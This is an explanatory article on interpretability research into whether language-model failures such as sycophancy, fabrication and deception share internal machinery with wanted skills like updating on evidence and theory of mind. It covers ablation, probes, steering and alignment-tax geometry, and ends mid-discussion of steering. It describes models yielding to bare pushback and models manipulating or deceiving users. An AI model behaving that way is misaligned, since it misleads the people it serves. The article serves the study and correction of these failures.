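# When an Unwanted Behavior Shares Machinery with a Wanted Capability

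## What it means for a failure and a skill to share machinery

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have failures that look closely related to their skills. They state invented facts as fluently as true ones, and they defer to users who are wrong as well as to those who are right. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these models, have begun to ask whether such a failure and the skill it resembles use the same internal parts, in which case removing the failure may damage the skill.

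*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two short exchanges. In the first, a user asks for Brendan Canty's occupation, and the model correctly answers that he is a musician. The user expresses doubt without giving a reason, and the model switches to "poet". In the second, a user asks who composed Violin Concerto No. 1, and the model wrongly names Tchaikovsky. The user supplies a reference note about Max Bruch's concerto, and the model switches to Bruch.

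Whether a developer can stop the switch to "poet" and keep the switch to Bruch depends on whether the same process in the model produces both. If one process responds to pressure and a separate one responds to evidence, there is little difficulty. But if a single process revises the answer whenever something in the conversation goes against it, a developer who weakens that process loses the good correction too.

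Three unwanted behaviors may each share machinery with a wanted capability. Fabrication, which most papers call hallucination, is a confident statement of something the model has no basis for. It may draw on the fluent generalization that lets a model handle questions it has never seen. Sycophancy, which is accommodating a user's views or feelings too much, may draw on ordinary responsiveness to the user. Deception may draw on theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want and know.

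### How a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the vector as a shared channel. The components of each layer read from it and add their results back to it:

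vector out = vector in + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. In the Canty exchange, they let the model's later reply depend on the question, the earlier reply and the user's doubt. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

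Weights are the numbers that determine how heads and neurons transform their inputs. Training sets them, and they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the values that heads and neurons produce on a particular input, so they change with every token.

In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Later training turns the result into an assistant. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method, in which people rate the model's outputs and developers train the model on those ratings. Nobody assigns a skill to a particular neuron at any stage. Training keeps whatever arrangement of weights scores well, and an arrangement in which one part serves two behaviors can score very well.

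Researchers seldom find a neuron in a model that is devoted to a single concept. For example, one neuron may respond to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Concepts often correspond better to directions, which are patterns across many activations. The further the activations extend along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation, since some concepts have more complicated shapes.

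A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but models seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that they do this by letting directions overlap. Suppose a network stores two features in a single number, using positive values for "this text is in French" and negative values for "this text mentions a dog". A decoder that ignores negative values can detect French, and one that ignores positive values can detect mentions of dogs. On a French text about a dog, the two signals cancel. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of error interference. It reports that when two features share one dimension, the error of a decoder that ignores negative values becomes negligible as the features get rarer, whereas every purely linear readout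 leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Superposition can make a failure and a skill overlap even when they are unrelated. It remains a hypothesis for large models, though, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several concepts even in a network with spare capacity.

Researchers intervene on this machinery in several ways. Ablation means switching off a component or removing a direction to see which behaviors change. Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove chosen knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as examples of polite disagreement.

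### Four meanings of "shared"

In the loosest sense, a failure and a skill share machinery when the same training pressure produced both. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) recounts the usual explanation of sycophancy, which is that people and automated raters give higher scores to responses that affirm the user, so training on those scores rewards agreement, even with falsehoods. Presumably the same scores also reward listening to users who are right. But two behaviors with a common origin may still depend on quite different parts of the network.

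"Shared" can also mean that the same weights, neurons or attention heads support both behaviors, so switching them off weakens both. Some of this sharing is trivial, because every behavior uses the same layers. Sharing is interesting when the failure and the skill both depend on parts that most other behaviors don't need.

Sharing machinery can also mean that the failure and the skill have overlapping directions in the model's activations. Pushing the activations away from the failure then pushes them away from the skill too, by an amount that depends on the angle between the two directions.

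Finally, the failure may be the skill applied to the wrong case. A translation program that renders the surname Baker as Boulanger is using its ordinary translation process on a word it should have left alone. Shapira and colleagues propose something similar for factual sycophancy, in which a model adopts a user's false claim. They see it as a failure within in-context updating, the general process by which models revise answers in light of new information, and they think the model gives too much weight to the user's bare assertion. One of their reasons is that models also adopt the same false claims from other sources, and do so more readily when the source looks reliable.

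A toy layer with two neurons shows how these meanings differ. Let "yielding" mean giving way to pushback that offers no evidence, and "updating" mean accepting evidence. Each behavior has a direction, written as a pair of activation values. The further the layer's activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the layer expresses the behavior.

| What the two behaviors share | Yielding | Updating | Effect of silencing neuron 1 | Effect of removing the yielding direction |
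|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training pressure | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Yielding disappears, updating is intact | Yielding disappears, updating is intact |
| Neurons, but not directions | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | Both fall by half | Yielding disappears, updating is intact |
| Part of a direction | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | Yielding disappears, updating falls to 64% | Yielding disappears, updating falls to 64% |
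| The whole process | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Both disappear | Both disappear |

The row with shared neurons but separate directions is the least intuitive. Both neurons take part in both behaviors, but the directions are perpendicular. Shi and colleagues note that, in general, rotating a set of perpendicular directions produces neurons with several meanings but no overlap between the directions. An experimenter who silenced neurons would therefore conclude that the two behaviors are inseparable, even though removing directions would separate them cleanly.

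Each arrangement needs a different remedy. If the failure and the skill share only the training pressure, a developer can remove the part that causes the failure, and should also correct the ratings so that later training does not bring it back. If they share neurons but not directions, removing the failure's direction works, but deleting neurons does harm. If the directions partly overlap, a developer can steer along only the part of the yielding direction that is perpendicular to updating. In the toy case, this means subtracting a multiple of (0.64, −0.48), which lowers yielding and leaves updating unchanged. Ma and colleagues tried a version of this on real models, with modest gains that varied from model to model. If the whole process is shared, no edit to these two neurons can help. The remedy has to act earlier, on whatever gives a bare "are you sure?" as much weight as a reference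 note, and that probably means more training.

A real model can fit more than one row. For factual sycophancy, there is some evidence for all four meanings. But only common parts and overlapping directions count as shared machinery in the strict sense, and only if both behaviors causally depend on them. Two behaviors can look alike in a model's activations without sharing machinery in this sense because, as Shapira and colleagues note, a representation can predict a behavior without helping to produce it.

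### Capabilities, dispositions and two kinds of overlap

A capability is something a model can do, and a disposition is something it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which calls dispositions "propensities", distinguishes the two by how they affect success. More of a capability helps, or at least does no harm, whereas a disposition can be too strong or too weak. In one of the paper's examples, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless model would err by taking the 1% chance and an over-cautious one by taking the certain $10. The paper lists sycophancy as a propensity, and one of the four propensities it measures is the tendency to make claims about things one does not know, which is close to fabrication.

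Each of the three pairs joins an unwanted disposition to a wanted capability. A model needs some theory of mind to deceive well, but it could have a strong theory of mind and never deceive. Developers can therefore target either the disposition or the capability. Bengio and colleagues describe the same choice for programming, where strong coding skills are valuable to legitimate users but also useful for cyberattacks. A developer can try to keep a dangerous skill from forming by filtering the training data, or can leave the skill in place and train the model to refuse harmful requests. For the three pairs, targeting the disposition is more attractive, provided that it can be separated from the capability.

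Correcting sycophancy means bringing the deference that underlies it into the right range, not eliminating it. A model with no tendency to defer to users would have ignored the note about Bruch. Reaching the right range is harder with a tool that can only reduce deference.

Overlaps also differ in their cause. An overlap is incidental if it arises because the network packs many unrelated features into limited space, as with the French text and the dog, and intrinsic if the two behaviors need the same computation. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) makes this distinction precise by considering ever wider networks. The overlap that would remain in the best arrangement even with unlimited space is intrinsic, and any overlap beyond that in an actual network is incidental.

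Young derives a test from this, which is to measure how much a skill suffers from safety training in models of increasing width. If the damage shrinks, the overlap was incidental, and the problem will go away in bigger models. If the damage levels off, the overlap is intrinsic. This prediction comes from a simplified geometric theory and assumes that the number of skills competing for space grows more slowly than the width. Training that keeps subjects separate may also help. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, a 2026 experiment on small models, models whose training had kept biology more separate from other subjects lost less of their other knowledge when the experimenters removed the biology.

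The Canty and Bruch exchanges probably involve both kinds of overlap. In both, the model has to detect an objection, keep track of its earlier answer and replace it, and it is hard to see how extra capacity would make those steps differ. A method that separates the two behaviors would most likely have to act on a further step, checking whether the objection came with a reason.

### Removal without loss

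The alignment tax is the capability a model loses when developers make it safer or better behaved. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured it early on by giving models a 4,600-word prompt of fictional conversations, meant to elicit helpful, honest and harmless behavior, and then testing them on writing Python functions. Small models did worse with the prompt, while large ones did about as well as without it. The large models' results are encouraging for coding, but they are weak evidence about skills closer to the behavior the prompt was meant to change, such as knowing when to defer to a user.

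An average over many tests can mislead in a similar way. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) followed a four-billion-parameter model through training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Performance stayed within five percentage points of the original on an extraction task, fell slightly on a JSON task, and degraded severely on a routing task. The five-point margin matters because a small, noisy test can easily miss a large loss, so "no significant difference" proves little. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than a margin fixed in advance.

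How closely the tests resemble the failure matters even more. Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights that supported yielding to users, about one in ten million of those eligible. Reading comprehension, factual recall and code generation held up, as did learning the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, a skill already fairly close to the failure. Only the last test, which used corrections from experts, reference works and tools, showed any harm. The models accepted fewer of these corrections, including some that would have fixed a wrong answer.

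A claim of removal without loss needs evidence that the failure is gone on new questions and phrasings, beyond the examples used to remove it, and that the skill survives where it most resembles the failure. Ma and colleagues score both together, measuring how often pressure alone turns a right answer into a wrong one and how often evidence turns a wrong answer into a right one. A model that never changed its answers would score zero on both measures, which is the best possible score for pressure but the worst for evidence. They also present the same evidence as the user's own opinion, which detects a model that has learned to resist users regardless of the evidence they offer.

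Developers have to choose part of the standard themselves. Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be true, because the model has no answer key. This is enough to distinguish Canty from Bruch, but it doesn't settle how far a model should move for a user who claims to be a doctor and cites nothing. Until a developer decides that, the same drop in deference could count as fixing the failure or as damaging the skill.

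## How to test whether two behaviors use the same parts of a network

Much of the evidence that two behaviors share machinery doesn't show that both causally depend on the same parts, because weaker evidence is easier to collect. From weakest to strongest, researchers can test whether the behaviors rise and fall together across models, whether searches for the components behind each find the same ones, whether a classifier trained on one behavior predicts the other, and whether disabling the parts that support one behavior affects the other.

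### Correlation across models

If the models that flatter most are also the quickest to accept evidence, a shared mechanism would explain the correlation, but so would differences in size or training, or a single broken model in the sample.

A single broken model can make two skills look closely related, as the results in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) show. Sinha, Garg and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with six methods of learning from preferences and scored every version, including the original, on a conversation benchmark. Five of the trained versions stayed close to the original's average of 6.33 out of 10, while the sixth collapsed to 2.12, with low scores in every category. The mathematics and roleplay scores correlate at 0.99 across all seven versions, but at only 0.38 when the collapsed version is left out.

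A missing correlation between two behaviors also proves little about whether they share parts of a network. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with the same base weights but different later training. Sycophancy was 39% in the older model and only 3.5% in the newer one, but both models used many of the same attention heads for sycophancy and for telling false statements from true ones. Of the 72 heads that mattered most for sycophancy in each model, 57 in the older model and 51 in the newer one were also among the top 72 for detecting false statements.

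### Overlap of components

Researchers often use activation patching to find the components behind a behavior. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail and need different answers, copy a component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. The components with the largest effects make up the behavior's circuit. Researchers can then count how many components the circuits for two behaviors have in common.

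*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits that GPT-2 Medium, a tiny model by today's standards, uses for two tasks. In the first, Matthew and Robert are at school, Robert gives a ring to someone, and the model has to supply "Matthew". In the second, the model reads a list of three colored objects and has to name the color of one. In both, some attention heads detect a repeated word, and later "mover" heads copy the answer from the text. The two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads (78%). By comparison, the circuit for completing a date range with a plausible end year had 18 components and shared only four with the color circuit and three with the name circuit.

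Their follow-up experiment is better evidence than the count. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the color questions right. Three heads that suppress the wrong name in the name task were spreading their attention over all the colors, and a fourth head, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, was nearly inactive. Merullo and colleagues used what they knew about the name task to choose a repair, forcing all four heads to attend to the wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colors, as expected from the name circuit.

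Counting the most important components that two tasks have in common can miss real sharing. In the larger GPT-2 XL, the two tasks' ten most important heads did not overlap, although several heads played the same role in both tasks. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports a similar pattern across six instruction-following tasks, which shared a division of labor between heads and neurons but had limited overlap in the most important individual heads and neurons.

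Methods that select as few neurons as possible can also miss sharing. If five neurons always fire together, such a method may keep one, more or less arbitrarily, and drop the other four. For a second behavior that depends on the same five, it may keep a different one, so the two behaviors look separate. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found that 19 of 22 neurons selected this way had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the method left out. Repeating the selection on resampled data shows how arbitrary the choice is.

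A high count of shared components can also mean little, because some components serve every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. With attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, even the circuits for addition and science questions overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani object that earlier reuse studies, including the GPT-2 one, did not distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. This is a fair objection to the 78% figure, but less so to the repair experiment.

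Measured overlap also depends heavily on how components are ranked. Li and Subramani ranked components in two ways and measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, whereas circuits for two different tasks, ranked by one of the methods, overlapped by 0.56. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) gives a smaller example from the translation of grammatical gender. The heads for different language pairs overlapped a lot when ranked by their attention to the relevant word, and far less when ranked by their effect on accuracy.

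### Probes and directions

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. If a probe trained to detect one behavior also detects another, the activations contain some information common to both. Pandey trained probes on prompts in which a user held a right or a wrong belief, then tested them on isolated true and false statements. In three models, the probes ranked a random pair of true and false statements correctly 83–85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the fourth and smallest model, the figure was 61%.

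A probe can find information that the model does not use. Pandey trained two models against sycophancy, and sycophancy fell by 93% in one and 46% in the other. The probes still transferred almost exactly as well as before, so the information they detected did not determine how often the models gave in.

Researchers also compare directions. They usually compute a behavior's direction as the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, and then take the cosine of the angle between two such directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The trouble is that activations are correlated, so many of these differences contain a common component that has nothing to do with either behavior, such as the tone of the prompts. Suppose each direction consists of a common part of length 2 and a part of length 1 that is specific to the behavior, with the specific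 parts perpendicular to each other and to the common part. Then:

cosine = (2 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8

A fair baseline for a high cosine between two behaviors' directions is the cosine between each of those directions and the directions of unrelated behaviors in the same model. Comparing it with the value near 0 that two random directions would give can make the evidence of sharing look stronger than it is. In Pandey, the cosine between sycophancy and judging false statements ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, but for agreement on matters of opinion it stayed below 0.14, even though many of the same heads were involved. The high values were therefore at least not an automatic result of using the same heads.

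### Ablation and double dissociation

Ablation tests dependence directly, but a single ablation is hard to interpret. Neurologists have long had the same problem with brain injuries. If a patient can still name objects but can't form a grammatical sentence, the two abilities may use different regions, or grammar may simply be more fragile, so that almost any injury affects it first. A second patient with the reverse pattern rules out the fragility explanation. This is called a double dissociation, where one intervention removes A but spares B and another does the reverse. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) applies the clinical approach to language models, ablating components and comparing the resulting errors with those of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

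The numbers in this table are invented. They give the share of test cases in which a model shows each behavior after an experimenter switches off a set of neurons.

| Neurons switched off (invented data) | Yields to bare pushback | Accepts a correction backed by evidence | Solves arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Random set of equal size | 58% | 78% | 88% |
| Set P | 15% | 78% | 89% |
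| Set Q | 57% | 30% | 88% |
| Set R | 14% | 25% | 87% |
| Set S | 5% | 8% | 12% |

Set P alone would show that yielding depends on something that accepting evidence doesn't require, unless yielding is just easier to disrupt. Set Q rules out that possibility, and together P and Q form a double dissociation. A developer who wanted to stop the yielding would switch off P.

Disabling set R damages both behaviors but not arithmetic, as expected if the behaviors share machinery. The weight-removal experiment by Shapira and colleagues gave roughly this pattern. It is consistent with the double dissociation, since two behaviors can share one step and differ in others. But R might contain some neurons that serve yielding and others that serve accepting evidence, so the experimenter should split it and test the pieces. R might also contain the neurons that produce a particular form of answer. *Causal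 Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own comparison of two yes-or-no tasks, where the shared part could be weighing the evidence or processing the answer. Testing R on an unrelated yes-or-no task would expose this problem, which the arithmetic test would miss.

Set S has simply wrecked the model. If the experimenter had tested only the first two behaviors, S would look like the best evidence of sharing in the table. The random set doesn't help here, because it shows what losing that many neurons costs on average, and S is far worse than average. Li and Subramani build such a control into their measure of how much a task needs its circuit:

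necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

This gives 0.72 for P and 0.88 for S when applied to yielding in the invented table, with rates in place of accuracies. Only the arithmetic column shows that S is useless.

Double dissociations do exist, at least between broad domains. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The researchers replaced those neurons' activations with ones from a version of the problem that had a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% in other domains, and the asymmetry held in both directions. Neurons for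 language tasks were the most selective. Replacing their activations lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere. Neurons for social reasoning, the domain that includes theory of mind, were much less selective, with drops of 7.9% on other social reasoning tasks and 2.0% elsewhere.

These results are only mildly encouraging for separating a failure from the skill closest to it. Tasks within a domain shared many neurons, and accepting evidence is presumably much closer to yielding than grammar is to arithmetic.

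Two tasks can appear to use the same parts of a network when the test ablates attention heads and MLP blocks, but different parts when it ablates individual neurons. When Li and Subramani ablated heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits under one ranking method, and 5.4 points more under the other. With individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. However, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example, so a task-specific circuit may still describe very little of how the model does the task.

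Whether two behaviors count as sharing parts of a network can depend on the definition of sharing. Pandey switched off the heads common to sycophancy and judging statements in Gemma-2-2B. Sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey calls the circuit shared because the same heads carry the signal "this is wrong" in both settings. But if sharing requires both behaviors to depend on the heads, this result is evidence against sharing, because only sycophancy changed substantially (a single dissociation). In Qwen3-8B, accuracy stayed at 50%, the rate expected from guessing on true-or-false questions, so the model probably had no ability to judge statements that switching off the heads could impair.

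### Compensation after an ablation

A skill can also survive an ablation because another part of the network takes over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off layers of a seven-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before, and later MLP layers that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss.

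Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families compensate when a single attention head is removed. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the effect came from normalization, which rescales the final vector and so amplifies whatever remains when a head's output is removed.

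In the invented table, the 78% for accepting evidence with Set P switched off could mean that the skill never used P, or that it used P and had a backup. To tell which, an experimenter can measure what P contributes in the intact network, or switch off the likely backups as well. Compensation also distorts comparisons of whole ablation maps. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) switched off each of 36 heads in turn and took similar patterns of accuracy loss on two arithmetic tasks as a sign of shared circuitry. If backups hide most of the losses, both maps will be close to zero everywhere and look alike even if the tasks use different heads.

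A developer who only wants to know whether one particular edit preserves a skill can count the skill as preserved even if it now relies on a backup part of the network. The reliance on a backup matters once further edits or training might damage that part.

### The same neurons in different states

Two behaviors can need the same neurons in different states, and switching neurons off can't reveal this. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for this in three seven-billion-parameter models. They trained each model to avoid harmful answers by rescaling neurons' activations without altering the weights, then ranked neurons by how much their activations had changed. Copying the activations of the top 20,000, between 3% and 6% of all neurons, into a model without the safety training recovered over 90% of the safety improvement. Copying the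 activations of random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

Chen and colleagues repeated the search with training for helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction. The rankings for safety and helpfulness were highly correlated, and the others much less so. About 15,000 neurons were important for both, and the researchers copied these neurons' activations between the safety-trained and helpfulness-trained versions of each model. In Llama-2, giving the safety-trained version the helpfulness-trained version's activations raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 and its harm score by 9.7. Copying in the other direction lowered the harm score by 12.9 and the helpfulness score by 3.5. The other two models changed in the same directions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness need different activation patterns in the same neurons.

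The size of that tax seems to vary a good deal, however. In Mistral, the reverse swap lowered harm by 11.9 and helpfulness by only 1.1. The training method is also a limitation, since developers usually change the weights themselves, which might let a model move the two behaviors into separate parts of the network. A neuron can also be in different states on different prompts, so a model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones could in principle use the safe pattern for the harmful ones and the helpful pattern for the rest, without conflict.

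## How overlap sets the price of removal

A developer may know that a failure and a skill share machinery without knowing how much of the skill the model will lose when the failure is removed. Young proposes a geometric model in which this loss depends mainly on the angle between two directions in the network's activations. The algebra takes only a few lines, but it is much less clear whether real networks satisfy the assumptions.

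### The best trade at a given angle

Young considers the activations at one layer and a change to them, written δ, which could come from steering or from training. The safety direction v has length 1 and points the way the developer wants the activations to move. If the aim is to remove a failure, v points directly away from that failure. The capability direction c also has length 1 and points the way a skill improves fastest. The safety gain ΔS is the distance that δ covers along v, and the change in the skill, ΔC, is the distance that it covers along c:

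ΔS = v · δ and ΔC = c · δ

A budget B limits the length of δ. It represents the penalty that developers often impose during training to keep the model's outputs close to the original's. Without a budget, the developer could increase the gain indefinitely by making δ longer.

Let α be the angle between v and c. Then v has a part along c and a part along some direction u at right angles to c:

v = c cos α + u sin α

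It follows that

ΔS = ΔC cos α + (u · δ) sin α

The first term is the safety that comes with the change in the skill, and the second is the safety that leaves the skill alone. By Pythagoras's theorem, a δ of length B that covers ΔC along c can cover at most √(B² − ΔC²) along u. The largest possible gain is therefore

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Young calls this curve the Pareto frontier, because no change within the budget gives more safety for the same effect on the skill.

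Removing a failure means pushing against its direction, so if the failure lies at 60° to the skill, α is 120°, not 60°. With B = 1, a push directly against the failure reduces it by 1 and the skill by 0.5. A developer who leaves the skill unchanged can still reduce the failure by 0.87. If the failure lies at only 10° to the skill, the direct push reduces the skill by 0.98, and a push that leaves the skill unchanged reduces the failure by only 0.17.

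| Angle between failure and skill | Skill lost in a straight push | Removal with the skill held fixed | Removal if the skill may fall by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

These numbers are distances in the space of activations, and a loss of 0.5 can mean a different number of exam questions for different skills. But they do show diminishing returns. At 60°, giving up the first 0.1 of the skill adds 0.04 of removal, and giving up the other 0.4 adds only 0.09 more, so a developer in that position should probably stop early.

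The toy layer with two neurons had the same geometry. Its partly overlapping directions for yielding and updating were 53° apart. The vector that lowered yielding without affecting updating, (0.64, −0.48), has length 0.8, the sine of 53°.

Removing the behavior without weakening the skill still uses the full allowed length of δ. At 10°, δ would have to be nearly six times as long to hold the skill fixed and still remove as much of the behavior as a push directly against it. A change that large may disturb many other things.

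### The tax rate and its missing sign

Young defines the alignment tax rate, τ, as the squared length of the part of v that lies within the space of skills the developer wants to protect. With a single skill, this is simply cos² α. The gain available at zero capability cost is then

B√(1 − τ)

Because τ is the square of the cosine, it doesn't show whether a skill rises or falls with safety. A skill at 120° to the safety direction and a skill at 60° to it both have τ = 0.25, but a straight push lowers the first by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5. Young calls the favorable case a negative tax, but elsewhere describes angles near 0° as the hard case, in which capability falls almost as much as safety rises. The frontier implies the opposite. At α = 0° it reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and skill rise together, and the conflict is near 180°. A high τ can therefore mean that the skill gains a lot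 or loses a lot, and a developer has to check the sign of the cosine to find out which. For example, a change that made a model check whether an objection comes with a reason might both reduce yielding to pressure and improve the use of evidence.

Small overlaps with many skills can also add up. If two protected skills each have a tax rate of 0.25, the joint rate is 0.5 when the skills are perpendicular and 0.25 when they coincide. With a hundred mutually perpendicular skills, each at a cosine of 0.1 to the safety direction, τ reaches 1, and the behavior can't be removed without changing at least one skill. Yet a straight push would change each skill by only 0.1, so a developer who tolerates small losses can do much better than one who insists that nothing change.

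When a developer removes two failures at once, the angle between the two removal directions also matters. Suppose they are perpendicular. With B = 1 and no skill to protect, the developer can gain 0.71 on both. If a skill must stay fixed and each removal alone would lower it by 0.5, the best equal gain drops to 0.5. If one removal would lower the skill by 0.5 and the other would raise it by 0.5, their effects cancel and the developer can still gain 0.71 on both. Young's general formula for this is a partial correlation, which measures how two quantities relate when a third is held constant. Two failures that draw on the same skill in the same way should therefore be harder to remove together than either one alone would suggest.

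### What wider models might change

Young splits the tax into a part that shrinks as models widen and a part that does not. The part that remains, τ₀, comes from intrinsic overlap. For the rest, Young treats the skills unrelated to the failure as random directions. In a space with d dimensions, the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d, so m′ unrelated skills contribute about m′/d:

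τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

With a hundred unrelated skills and an intrinsic part of 0.25, τ is about 0.35 at a width of 1,000, and the free gain is 0.81 of the budget. Increasing the width to 10,000 lowers τ to about 0.26 and raises the free gain to 0.86. Further widening would not raise it above 0.87.

The incidental overlap between one failure and one unrelated skill is tiny. At a width of 4,096, the typical cosine between two random directions is 1/64, or about 0.016. Pandey measured far higher cosines between the directions for sycophancy and for judging false statements, and random packing can't plausibly explain them. On Young's model, that overlap would have to be intrinsic, unless it came from something else the two sets of prompts had in common. However, Young acknowledges that real networks learn structured representations, which could pack some unrelated features much closer together than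 chance would.

Young proposes telling the two parts apart by plotting the drop in performance on each skill against model width and checking whether the drop keeps shrinking or levels off. This is still only a prediction, and Young leaves the experiment to future work.

The test would also be hard to interpret. If the number of unrelated skills grows in proportion to the width, m′/d stays constant and a capability loss from incidental overlap looks permanent. A common component in the prompts could have the same effect, because widening the model wouldn't remove it. Wider models are also usually deeper and better trained, so a loss that shrinks with width might have nothing to do with packing.

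Some indirect evidence supports the claim that overlap shrinks as models get wider. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the vectors that models use to score each possible next token. In four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between these vectors was roughly proportional to 1/width, as in Young's formula. But a vector for an output token is much simpler than a direction for refusing a request or accepting a correction.

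*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) offers evidence that is closer to the subject but weaker. Across eight Pythia models, scores on a truthfulness benchmark fell as scores on a reasoning benchmark rose (a correlation of −0.989). Among large models from several families, the two rose together. Dividing the scores by model width made the correlation positive in all five families where Amin tried it, which Amin takes as a sign that narrow models lack room for both abilities. But Amin acknowledges that dividing two scores by the same growing number can by itself create a positive correlation. Phi models, whose developers curated the training data, also showed no conflict at any size tested, so width can't be the whole explanation. These correlations compare different models, so they don't measure how much capability a single model would lose if a failure were removed from it.

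Young's example of intrinsic overlap is persuasive writing. Persuasion and manipulation both require modeling the reader's beliefs, choosing a framing that resonates and anticipating objections. This is a good reason to expect that no amount of scaling will separate the two abilities. The argument is less convincing for the tendency to manipulate, which a developer might remove by changing when the model uses the ability. The angle for such a change could be far more favorable.

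### Steering with linear gains and quadratic costs

Distances along directions measure a model's outputs only indirectly. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) use the probabilities of answers instead. They measure alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus that of a misaligned one, and helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer. Under their assumptions, alignment at first rises linearly with the size of the steering vector, while helpfulness falls quadratically.

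The linear gain follows from how a language model turns scores into probabilities. It exponentiates them, so adding to an answer's score multiplies its odds. Suppose that each unit of steering raises the score of every aligned answer, relative to every misaligned one, by at least k. Steering with strength r then multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e^(kr). In terms of alignment, with A₀ as its value before steering, the first theorem is

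alignment ≥ tanh(kr/2 + arctanh A₀)

(The paper's main text omits the ½, but the proof produces it.) If k is 1 and the model initially gives aligned answers 25% of the time, steering strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 raise this to at least 48%, 71%, 87% and 95%. The increase is nearly linear at first, then flattens. A model that almost never gives an aligned answer needs stronger steering before the nearly linear part begins.

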